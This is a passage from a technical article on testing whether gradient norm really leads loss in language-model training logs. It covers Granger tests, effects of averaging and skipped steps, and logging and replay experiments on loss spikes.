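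Merging also reduces the number of rows, which lowers $F$ even if the relationship stays the same, so partial R-squared is better to compare. The table gives its expected value with one lag for the two averaged examples above (coupling alone and a real one-step lead).

| Steps per row | Coupling alone | Real one-step lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.089 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.095 | 0.20 |
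| 10 | 0.088 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.082 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.027 |

Merging rows helps distinguish a false lead from a real one if the original log has two steps per row. As the rows grow from two steps to eight, the false lead more than doubles, while the real one falls by more than half. If the log starts with ten steps per row, both leads fade at nearly the same rate, and sampling error would easily hide the difference.

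A lead that grows when rows are merged into longer intervals suggests an artefact but doesn't prove one, because a real delayed effect can produce the same pattern. If a change in gradient norm takes five steps to affect loss, a one-lag test on two-step rows will miss the effect, but the same test on four-step rows can find it.

### Running the log backwards

If one metric really drives another, reversing the order of the rows should weaken or reverse the apparent lead. Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015), in *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality*, turn this idea into a test:

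1. For each direction, take the logarithm of the error variance when predicting a metric from its own past, divided by the error variance when predicting it from both pasts.
2. Subtract the score for loss leading gradient norm from the score for gradient norm leading loss. This is the net score.
3. Reverse the rows and calculate the net score again.
4. Subtract the reversed net score from the original one. If the difference is significantly positive, conclude that gradient norm leads loss.

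They prove that the difference has the right sign when influence runs only one way and the innovations of the two series are uncorrelated. To test the method on coarser data, they simulated a VAR with five lags and random coefficients, in which one series drove another, then skipped or averaged steps to get series of 2,000 points. Over 300 runs at each interval, they counted how often each test found the true direction and the reverse. They plot these rates without listing them, but report that neither the net score nor the time-reversed test produced spurious causality. The standard Granger test was less robust.

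This result doesn't carry over to coupled training metrics, because the simulated data always contained a real one-way link and the innovations were uncorrelated. To see what happens without these conditions, we can calculate the difference score for the earlier models, in which neither metric influences the other. A positive score falsely indicates that gradient norm leads loss.

| Metrics | What the log contains | Difference score |
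|---|---|---|
| Slow state and random batch difficulty | Both metrics under the same rule, any interval | 0 |
| Coupling alone, $a=0$, $b=0.9$, $r=0.8$ | Every step | −0.77 |
| Coupling alone, same values | Ten-step averages | 0.34 |
| Coupling alone, same values | Every tenth step | −0.002 |
| Identical metrics, persistence 0.9 | Ten-step average of loss, last-step gradient norm | 0.92 |

The method handles the slow-state model correctly. Each metric in that model is a sum of independent signals that arrive in both metrics at the same step, so loss relates to past gradient norm exactly as it relates to future gradient norm. Reversing time therefore changes nothing, and the difference is zero. The ordinary Granger test finds a false lead in the same model, even when every step is in the log. But time reversal loses this symmetry, and the advantage that depends on it, if the slow state reaches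 gradient norm a few steps before it reaches loss. In simulations by Winkler and colleagues, time reversal could not rule out a hidden common cause.

The symmetry also breaks when coupled metrics differ in persistence. In the reversed log, the method predicts the earlier loss from a later row. The later gradient norm improves this prediction because it shows how much of the later loss came from a new shock. Gradient norm therefore appears to lead loss in the reversed log but not in the original, so the method wrongly concludes that loss leads gradient norm.

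Averaging over ten steps reverses this mistake, and the method then supports the same false lead from gradient norm to loss as the ordinary test. A stricter version requires the net lead to change direction when time is reversed, but the false lead still passes in this example, with a net score of 0.09 in the original order and −0.25 in reverse.

### When one metric has a record of every step

Training programs sometimes log one metric at every step and another only as averages over longer intervals. Analysts often average the per-step metric over the same intervals, which discards information. Ghysels and colleagues developed Granger tests that use each series at its own frequency, and they report that these tests have more power than the usual ones.

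If loss is averaged over ten steps but gradient norm is available for every step, each regression row contains one loss and ten gradient norms. The null hypothesis is that all ten coefficients on the previous row's gradient norms are zero in the equation for loss.

When metrics are coupled, using the separate values instead of their average can strengthen a false lead. In the worked example, adding the average gradient norm raises the explained variance in averaged loss from 27.5 to 33.9 percent, while adding all ten gradient norms instead raises it to 39.6 percent, because the separate values show more precisely when the shared shocks arrived. With 200 rows, $F$ for the ten added coefficients is about 3.8, above the 5 percent threshold of about 1.9.

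If a log records loss at every step and averages only gradient norm, a test that includes enough past losses correctly finds no lead from gradient norm to loss in the coupling model. Past losses in that model contain everything that helps predict future loss, so no summary of past gradient norms can improve the prediction. For the same reason, a test for a lead from loss to gradient norm needs gradient norm recorded at every step.

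Old TensorBoard files are worth searching for step-by-step loss, even if gradient norm was logged only as an average. A test of whether gradient norm predicts loss should use only averages that end before the loss being predicted. A complete record of loss doesn't stop a slowly changing training state and batch difficulty from making one metric falsely appear to lead the other.

### Recovering the step-level model

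Another approach is to recover the one-step influences from the coarse log. An example from Tank and colleagues shows why this is hard. The first series depends on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.8 and on the second series' previous value with a coefficient of 0.5. The second series depends only on its own previous value, with a coefficient of −0.8. (The paper prints −0.5, but its result requires −0.8.) Over two steps, the second series affects the first by $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.8) = 0$. A log of every second step therefore shows no lagged link between the two series, but their innovations within a row have a correlation of about −0.23.

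Same-step coupling creates ambiguity even when no steps are missing. Winkler and colleagues describe two series with persistences of 0.7 and 0.9 and an innovation correlation of 0.6, in which the first seems to affect the second one step later with a coefficient of −0.12. Two independent hidden signals, also with persistences of 0.7 and 0.9, produce the same variances and correlations if the first series records one signal and the second records a mixture of both. If the noise is normally distributed, no amount of data can show which description is right.

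Noise that is not normally distributed can make it possible to estimate how much carries over from one step to the next. Many shocks arrive between two rows of a last-step log, and each has partly faded by the next row. Variances and correlations show only their combined effect. If the shocks are skewed or have unusually many extreme values, independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, can estimate how much each shock contributes, and the carryover can be calculated from those contributions.

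In 2015, Mingming Gong and co-authors used this idea to prove that the one-step coefficients can be recovered from skipped data when the shocks to different series are independent. Tank and colleagues extended the proof to series with same-step coupling. The extension requires a model with one lag, a known logging interval and one independent shock per series. The shocks must also have different, asymmetric distributions.

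The pure coupling model can meet these conditions, because two independent shocks can produce the correlated innovations. With enough data, the method should estimate no influence in either direction. The model with a slow state, batch difficulty and separate gradient noise doesn't meet them, because it has three shocks for only two metrics. The logging interval also matters in practice, because each row of a 100-step log combines 200 shocks from two metrics.

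For averaged data, *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series* (Gong et al., 2017) proves a similar result for independent, non-normal noise, under some further technical conditions. But *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data* (Fan, Gong and Zhang, 2024) points out that averaging makes noise closer to normal. If each step's shock has a skewness of 2, which is strongly asymmetric, the average of 100 independent shocks has a skewness of only 0.2. With 200 rows, the standard error of a skewness estimate is about 0.17, so the asymmetry needed to recover the direction would be barely detectable.

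### Treating long averages as independent rows

When intervals are very long, researchers sometimes ignore the order of the rows and look for causal directions within each row. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance*, derive the reason this can work. If $X_t = A X_{t-1} + e_t$ at each step, averaging both sides over a row of $m$ steps gives

$$\bar X = A\bar X + \bar e - \frac{A}{m}\left(X_{\text{end}} - X_{\text{previous end}}\right) .$$

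As $m$ grows, the last term disappears, and the lagged influences in $A$ become influences within a row. This happens more slowly when persistence is higher. For a single metric with 100 steps per row, the last term is about 29 percent as large as the averaged noise when persistence is 0.9, and about 79 percent as large when it is 0.99.

The derivation also assumes that the noise in different series is independent. Metrics computed on the same batch violate this assumption because their noise is correlated, even when neither metric influences the other. A method that relies on the assumption may report this correlation as a causal link, and having each row cover a longer interval won't correct the mistake.

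Adding average batch difficulty to the analysis may not remove the correlation either. Suppose loss and gradient norm both equal the square of batch difficulty. Two batches with difficulties of 1 and 1 have an average difficulty of 1 and an average loss of 1. Two batches with difficulties of 0 and 2 also have an average difficulty of 1, but their average loss is 2. Average gradient norm also rises from 1 to 2, so the metrics remain perfectly correlated among rows with the same average difficulty. Fan and colleagues prove that controlling for an averaged common cause works if the relationships are partly linear. In this example, it would be enough for either metric to be linear in difficulty.

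*On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (Luo, Sun and Zhang, 2026) gives a more recent and stricter result for measurements that combine many independent samples. The causal relations are guaranteed to survive only if the measurement is a sum or weighted average and the relations are linear, apart from a constant. The paper studies gene data, and training steps are not independent samples, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a training log. But a log can also fail both conditions, because the relation between loss and gradient size is curved and a maximum gradient norm is not a sum or weighted average.

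### Methods that keep several explanations open

An algorithm can return every step-level explanation that fits the log instead of choosing one. *Rate-Agnostic (Causal) Structure Learning* (Plis, Danks and colleagues, 2015) does this for data with skipped steps, without assuming a known sampling interval. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) turns the search into a constraint problem that a general-purpose solver can handle. For a training log, the candidate explanations must include those in which two metrics share a cause at the same step. Otherwise the algorithm can't return the explanation in which the batch moves both metrics.

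A complete record of a third variable could narrow the possibilities. In *P-stationary structural equation modeling*, Reiter (2026) considers a chain in which $u$ affects $v$ and $v$ affects $w$. If $u$ is recorded at every step, the effect of $v$ on $w$ can be recovered even when the records of $v$ and $w$ have gaps. This uses $u$ as an instrument, a variable that affects $w$ only through $v$. Batch difficulty can't be an instrument for the effect of gradient norm on loss, because it also changes loss directly.

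Reiter also cites a result that doesn't need non-normal noise. If at least one series is logged at every step, the variances and correlations determine the step-level VAR for almost all possible coefficients. The exceptions could include every model in which gradient norm has exactly zero effect on loss, because those models are a vanishingly small part of all possible models. So the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique answer in the case that a researcher wants to rule out.

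### When the log shows no lead

A test that finds no lead is informative only if it could have detected one of plausible size. Suppose loss has a persistence of 0.9 per step, and independent variations in gradient norm change it one step later with a coefficient of 0.2. Both metrics have shocks with variance 1. With every step logged, the test needs about 200 rows for an 80 percent chance of detecting the lead at the 5 percent level. With only every tenth step logged, it needs about 6,300 rows, or 63,000 steps, because most of the effect has faded or is obscured by new shocks by the next row.

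The continuous-time model of Barnett and Seth can help with longer and more varied delays, because it allows an influence to arrive over a range of delays. They define Granger causality for predictions any chosen length of time ahead, then calculate how much of it remains at each sampling interval. They recommend choosing the sampling rate from knowledge of the system's time scales.

Training updates happen only at discrete steps, so a continuous-time model makes sense only for changes that last many steps. It can help a researcher judge whether a suspected delay would be visible at the log's interval, but not whether an observed lead comes from a shared batch. For short delays, the step-by-step simulation is a better guide. A researcher can estimate the test's power for that log by adding a lagged effect of a chosen size to the simulation and counting how often the test detects it.

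## What should be logged or rerun to settle the direction?

Recording every metric at every step of a new run removes the false leads that come from averaging or skipping steps, but not those that come from batch difficulty and the slow state. Researchers can remove much of the effect of batch difficulty by computing the metrics on the same examples each time, or by comparing models that trained on the same batches. To learn whether large gradients change later loss, they have to alter an update and measure the loss that follows.

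### Recording every step

Storage is rarely a good reason to skip steps when logging metrics. Logging ten metrics at each of a million steps produces ten million numbers, which take up 80 megabytes at 8 bytes each. By comparison, the final weights of the smallest model in *K2-Horizon*, which has 0.9 billion parameters, take up 2.2 gigabytes.

Logging every step can slow training, because the program may have to wait each time it copies a number from the GPU. It can avoid most of the waiting by keeping the values on the GPU and copying them together every 100 steps. The K2 Team recorded the loss at every step of their 375-billion-parameter run, and a monitoring program read the recent values every 30 minutes, so per-step logging is practical even at that scale.

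Besides the loss, each row should hold:

- the learning rate, and the gradient norm both before and after clipping
- the attempt number as well as the step number, because a run that returns to a checkpoint trains the same steps again
- a label that identifies the batch.

Logging the attempt number is important. In the first phase of the 375-billion-parameter run, 69 percent of the loss spikes happened on attempts that the K2 Team later discarded. A log that keeps only the final attempt would miss those spikes, and a log that mixes attempts without labeling them would contain jumps that never happened in training.

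Storing an 8-byte label for every training sequence would take about 21 gigabytes for the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, which trained on 2,432 sequences per step for 1.1 million steps. Storing an 8-byte fingerprint of each batch would take 9 megabytes. These fingerprints are enough to check whether two runs used the same batch, but not to rebuild it. LLM360, the open-model project behind K2-Horizon, published the full sequence of 1.4 trillion training tokens for an earlier model, K2-65B, along with more than 40 metric curves.

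If a dashboard needs a shorter log, the program can also store each metric's mean, last value and maximum in separate columns. With one row per 100 steps, this adds only 2.4 megabytes. Each column should be named after the statistic it holds, because training tools differ in which one they log by default.

### How much of the change in loss comes from the batch?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, split the change in training loss from one step to the next into two parts:

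$$L(\theta_{t+1};B_{t+1})-L(\theta_t;B_t)=\underbrace{L(\theta_{t+1};B_{t+1})-L(\theta_t;B_{t+1})}_{\text{effect of the update}}+\underbrace{L(\theta_t;B_{t+1})-L(\theta_t;B_t)}_{\text{difference between batches}} .$$

The difference between batches was about 50 times as large as the effect of the update. The ratio will vary with batch size and learning rate, but little of an ordinary per-step log reflects the gradient's actual effect on loss. Even if gradient norm perfectly predicted the effect of each update, a regression on such a log would need roughly 10,000 steps for an 80 percent chance of detecting the link.

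### Measuring a fixed probe batch

A probe batch is a fixed set of examples that the program measures at every step but never trains on. Its loss and gradient norm change only when the parameters change, which removes the variation that comes from measuring a different batch at each step. In the earlier model with a slow state and batch difficulty, using a probe batch is enough to remove the false lead from gradient norm to loss.

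A probe batch can still produce a false link, because its difficulty depends on the current parameters. If training passes through a long stretch of code, for example, a probe made of news articles may become harder for a while, and both metrics measured on it will change. One metric could respond sooner than the other without influencing it.

Also, the update uses the training batch's gradient, not the probe's. To study how gradient norm affects loss through the update, a researcher can compare the training batch's gradient norm with the change in probe loss right after the update. The training batch can affect this change only through the update. But an unusual batch may produce a gradient that is both large and badly directed, so a link would show that the batch affected the probe loss, not that the size of its gradient did.

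The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which computes the loss. So a probe as large as the training batch adds about a third to the computation per step if it measures only loss, and doubles it if it also measures gradient norm. A probe one tenth as large adds 3 or 10 percent. Using the full probe for only 2,000 steps of a million-step run adds 0.2 percent to the run's total computation.

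*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) shows why a separate measurement can be worthwhile. Its experiments ordered training examples by their estimated influence on the model, and the training loss had large spikes. Runs with worse spikes did not do significantly worse on benchmarks. The paper suggests that the spikes came from less varied batches. A probe that stayed level while the training loss jumped could have confirmed this.

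### Subtracting a reference model's loss

The program can instead compute each training batch's loss under a second model with frozen parameters, and subtract it from the training loss. This removes the part of batch difficulty that the two models share.

Differences between batches can account for much of the variation in a model's loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data with different optimizers, measuring their losses on many batches of new text. At step 10,000, the losses of two 124-million-parameter models differed by a nearly constant 0.07 across batches. After 2,000 steps, every optimizer they compared with Adam had a concordance score above 0.95, where 1 means that two sets of losses differ only by a constant.

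With a score of 0.95, subtraction removes about 90 percent of the variance between batches. If the variation between batches was originally 50 times as large as the effect of an update, what remains would still be about 16 times as large. The regression would then need about 1,000 steps instead of 10,000.

The choice of reference model matters. The agreement held when one model was half as wide as the other, but failed when it was one twelfth as wide. It also failed when one model had trained on academic papers or code instead of web text. The comparisons used models at the same training step, so they don't show how long a frozen model remains a good reference.

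Running a reference model of the same size adds about a third to the compute for each training step. If the log identifies the batches, the researcher can compute the reference losses after the run, and only for the steps of interest. Subtracting these losses doesn't correct the gradient norm. That requires a comparison with the reference model's gradient norm, which triples the added compute, and the two models may agree in loss but not in gradient norm.

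| Method | What it removes | Added cost per step | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size probe batch | All differences between batches | A third for loss, double the total with gradient norm | Slow state; changes in how hard the probe is for the model |
| Frozen reference model | Difficulty shared by both models | A third for loss | Difficulty specific to the current parameters; slow state |
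| Second model trained on the same batches | Difficulty shared by both models | None if both runs already exist | Difficulty specific to each model; slow state |

### Models that trained on the same batches

The last method in the table can be used with K2-Horizon. Its 3.7-billion and 36-billion-parameter models saw the same batch as each other at every step, as did its 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, but the two pairs used different data orders.

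Suppose a researcher removes the trend from both losses in a pair, for example by subtracting a running median. What is left of each loss is a shared batch component plus variation specific to that model. If the two specific parts are independent, the correlation between the losses is

$$r=\sqrt{q_1 q_2} ,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of each loss's variance that come from the shared component. If the shares are 81 and 64 percent, the correlation is 0.72.

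Losses from models in different pairs should be almost uncorrelated, because those models did not see the same batch at the same step. If they are correlated, the detrending has probably left some of the common learning schedule in the data. The researcher can also correlate one model's loss with the loss of the other model in its pair at the next step. The two models have separate parameters, so a clear correlation would suggest that hard batches tend to follow each other.

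The same data allow a test for false leads. One model's gradient norm cannot affect another model's parameters, so if it helps predict the other model's next loss, the link must come from something the two runs share. The earlier slow-state model shows that this can happen when two models have separate slow states but the same batch difficulty. With the values from the first row of the slow-state model's table, adding the first model's past gradient norm raises the explained share of the second model's next loss from 0.226 to 0.338. As in the single-model case, gradient norm helps because it shows how hard the last batch was.

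No one appears to have published these correlations. *K2-Horizon* compares the overall shapes of the loss curves, using every 100th step. The K2 Team have made the training logs for all six models public, but a researcher would first need to check that the files contain every step and the gradient norm. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion-parameter models are the better pair to start with because they have the same width and the K2 Team rolled them back only six times in total, compared with 56 times for the other pair.

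### Replaying the same steps

Observing more runs can show what tends to happen together, but a rerun lets researchers change one thing at a time. They can return to a checkpoint and swap a suspicious batch with one from 500 steps later. If the jump in gradient norm moves with the batch, the batch is probably responsible. If the jump stays at the original step, the training state at that step is the more likely cause.

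Near step 199,555, the loss of the K2 Team's largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team replayed training from the checkpoint at step 199,500, ten times in all. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The team then went back further, to step 196,000, and training got past the steps where the loss had spiked. Four later attempts from step 199,500 also got past them.

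The repeated spikes don't separate the effect of the batches from that of the model's state, because each attempt replayed the same stretch of training from nearly the same state. The deeper rollback is more informative. If it used the same data order, the batches alone were not enough to cause the spike, because they were harmless to a model that reached them along a slightly different path. Small rounding differences could have produced that path, since they had about 3,500 steps to grow instead of 38. But the successful attempts from step 199,500 probably all started from the same new checkpoint, so this is closer to a comparison of two states than of eleven independent runs.

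The loss spiked again near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The team restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times, but got past the last spike only after going back to step 200,000. This suggests that the model remained vulnerable and that several different batches could set off a spike.

Similar evidence comes from PaLM, an earlier Google language model. Its developers replayed the batches from around the spikes, starting from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not return.

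### Skipping batches

In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tried removing the batches that set off spikes. They trained small language models at unusually high learning rates to make spikes common. They skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 steps and restored the optimizer's state from one or two steps earlier, but more spikes soon followed.

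In the same study, leaving out the 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest losses removed the large spikes but made the model learn less well. At the peak of one spike, a single prediction had a loss of 610. Replacing the last token before it with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. The size of the spike therefore depended heavily on the exact text.

The state determined whether such text could cause a spike. When Chen and colleagues let the model learn a scale for each value in its normalization layers, spikes became much rarer in all five pairs of runs with matching seeds. This agrees with the K2-Horizon replays, where a batch could determine when a spike happened, but only if the state made one possible.

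However, restoring the optimizer from one or two steps earlier is a weak test of its state, because a problem that built up over hundreds of steps would still be there. The K2 Team had to roll back about 3,500 steps. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the high learning rates make it uncertain how well the result applies to ordinary training.

Outside researchers could run a cleaner test with K2-65B, because LLM360 published checkpoints from two of its loss spikes and a matching normal checkpoint for each. Running the same batches through both checkpoints in a pair would show how much of the rise in loss and gradient norm comes from the model's weights rather than the batches. The published weights are enough to do this without a new training run.

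### Changing one update

None of these reruns isolates the effect of the gradient's size. For that, the experiment has to keep the batches and the starting state the same and change only the update:

1. Just before step $t$, save the parameters, the optimizer's running averages, the random-number state and the position in the data.
2. Compute the update from batch $B_t$ as usual.
3. Make four copies of the model and apply 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 times the update.
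4. Measure the loss of every copy on the next batch, $B_{t+1}$.
5. Repeat this at a few hundred steps, including some with unusually large gradient norms.

Batch difficulty and the slow state are the same for all four copies, so any difference in loss comes from the update. Suppose the next loss is 2.500 with no update, 2.497 with half the update, 2.496 with the normal update and 2.500 with double the update. The normal update lowers the loss by 0.004, but doubling it removes that gain. If the normal update gave a higher loss than half the update, it would be overshooting.

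Each test takes four forward passes, so 300 tests take about as much compute as 400 steps of training. The measurement has to use the next batch, not the one that produced the update. *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (2023) found that the loss depends on the learning rate very differently for those two kinds of batch. Averaging over several new batches would make the result steadier.

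Scaling the update tests the effect of step length. Testing gradient norm itself requires scaling the gradient before it reaches the optimizer. With Adam, this also changes the running averages, so the copies should continue for perhaps 50 steps on the same batches. Clipping can cancel the change if the gradient is already over the limit, but that would have been uncommon in the largest K2-Horizon run, where clipping affected 1.5 percent of steps in the first phase and 0.5 percent in the second.

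Keeping the batches the same matters even more over these longer comparisons. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the data order changed the loss of a 124-million-parameter model by about 0.016 on average, and changing only the initial parameters changed it by 0.011. When two runs shared both and had the same ratio of learning rate to weight size, their losses typically differed by only about 0.0025. To detect an effect of 0.004, a researcher would need roughly 200 pairs of runs with different data orders, but only about five pairs matched in these ways.

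*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the noise within a run is strongly correlated over time, so the 50 steps after a change are not 50 independent results. The sample size is closer to the number of altered updates than to the number of steps measured. Running the unaltered version twice would show how much the loss differs by chance.

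A spike may not recur in every rerun, so testing its cause takes several runs. Zhang and colleagues used 20 seeds per setting in their random-token experiments, but fewer may be enough when a spike is as repeatable as the one near step 199,538. If omitting one update reduced the chance of a spike from five in six to one in five, about ten replays with the update and ten without it would usually show the difference. Each replay would take about 40 steps. Omitting different updates in turn could then show which ones, if any, the spike depends on.

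Rerunning training from just before a spike is possible only if a checkpoint from that point still exists. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one per 5,000 steps long term. A training program could automatically keep the last checkpoint before each spike.

Ruling out the opposite direction, from loss to gradient norm, usually requires no experiment, because the loss value itself does not affect the gradient. The exception is when a program acts on the recorded loss. The K2 Team's monitor sent training back to an earlier checkpoint when the loss stayed too high for ten steps, so in that run a high loss could change later gradient norms.
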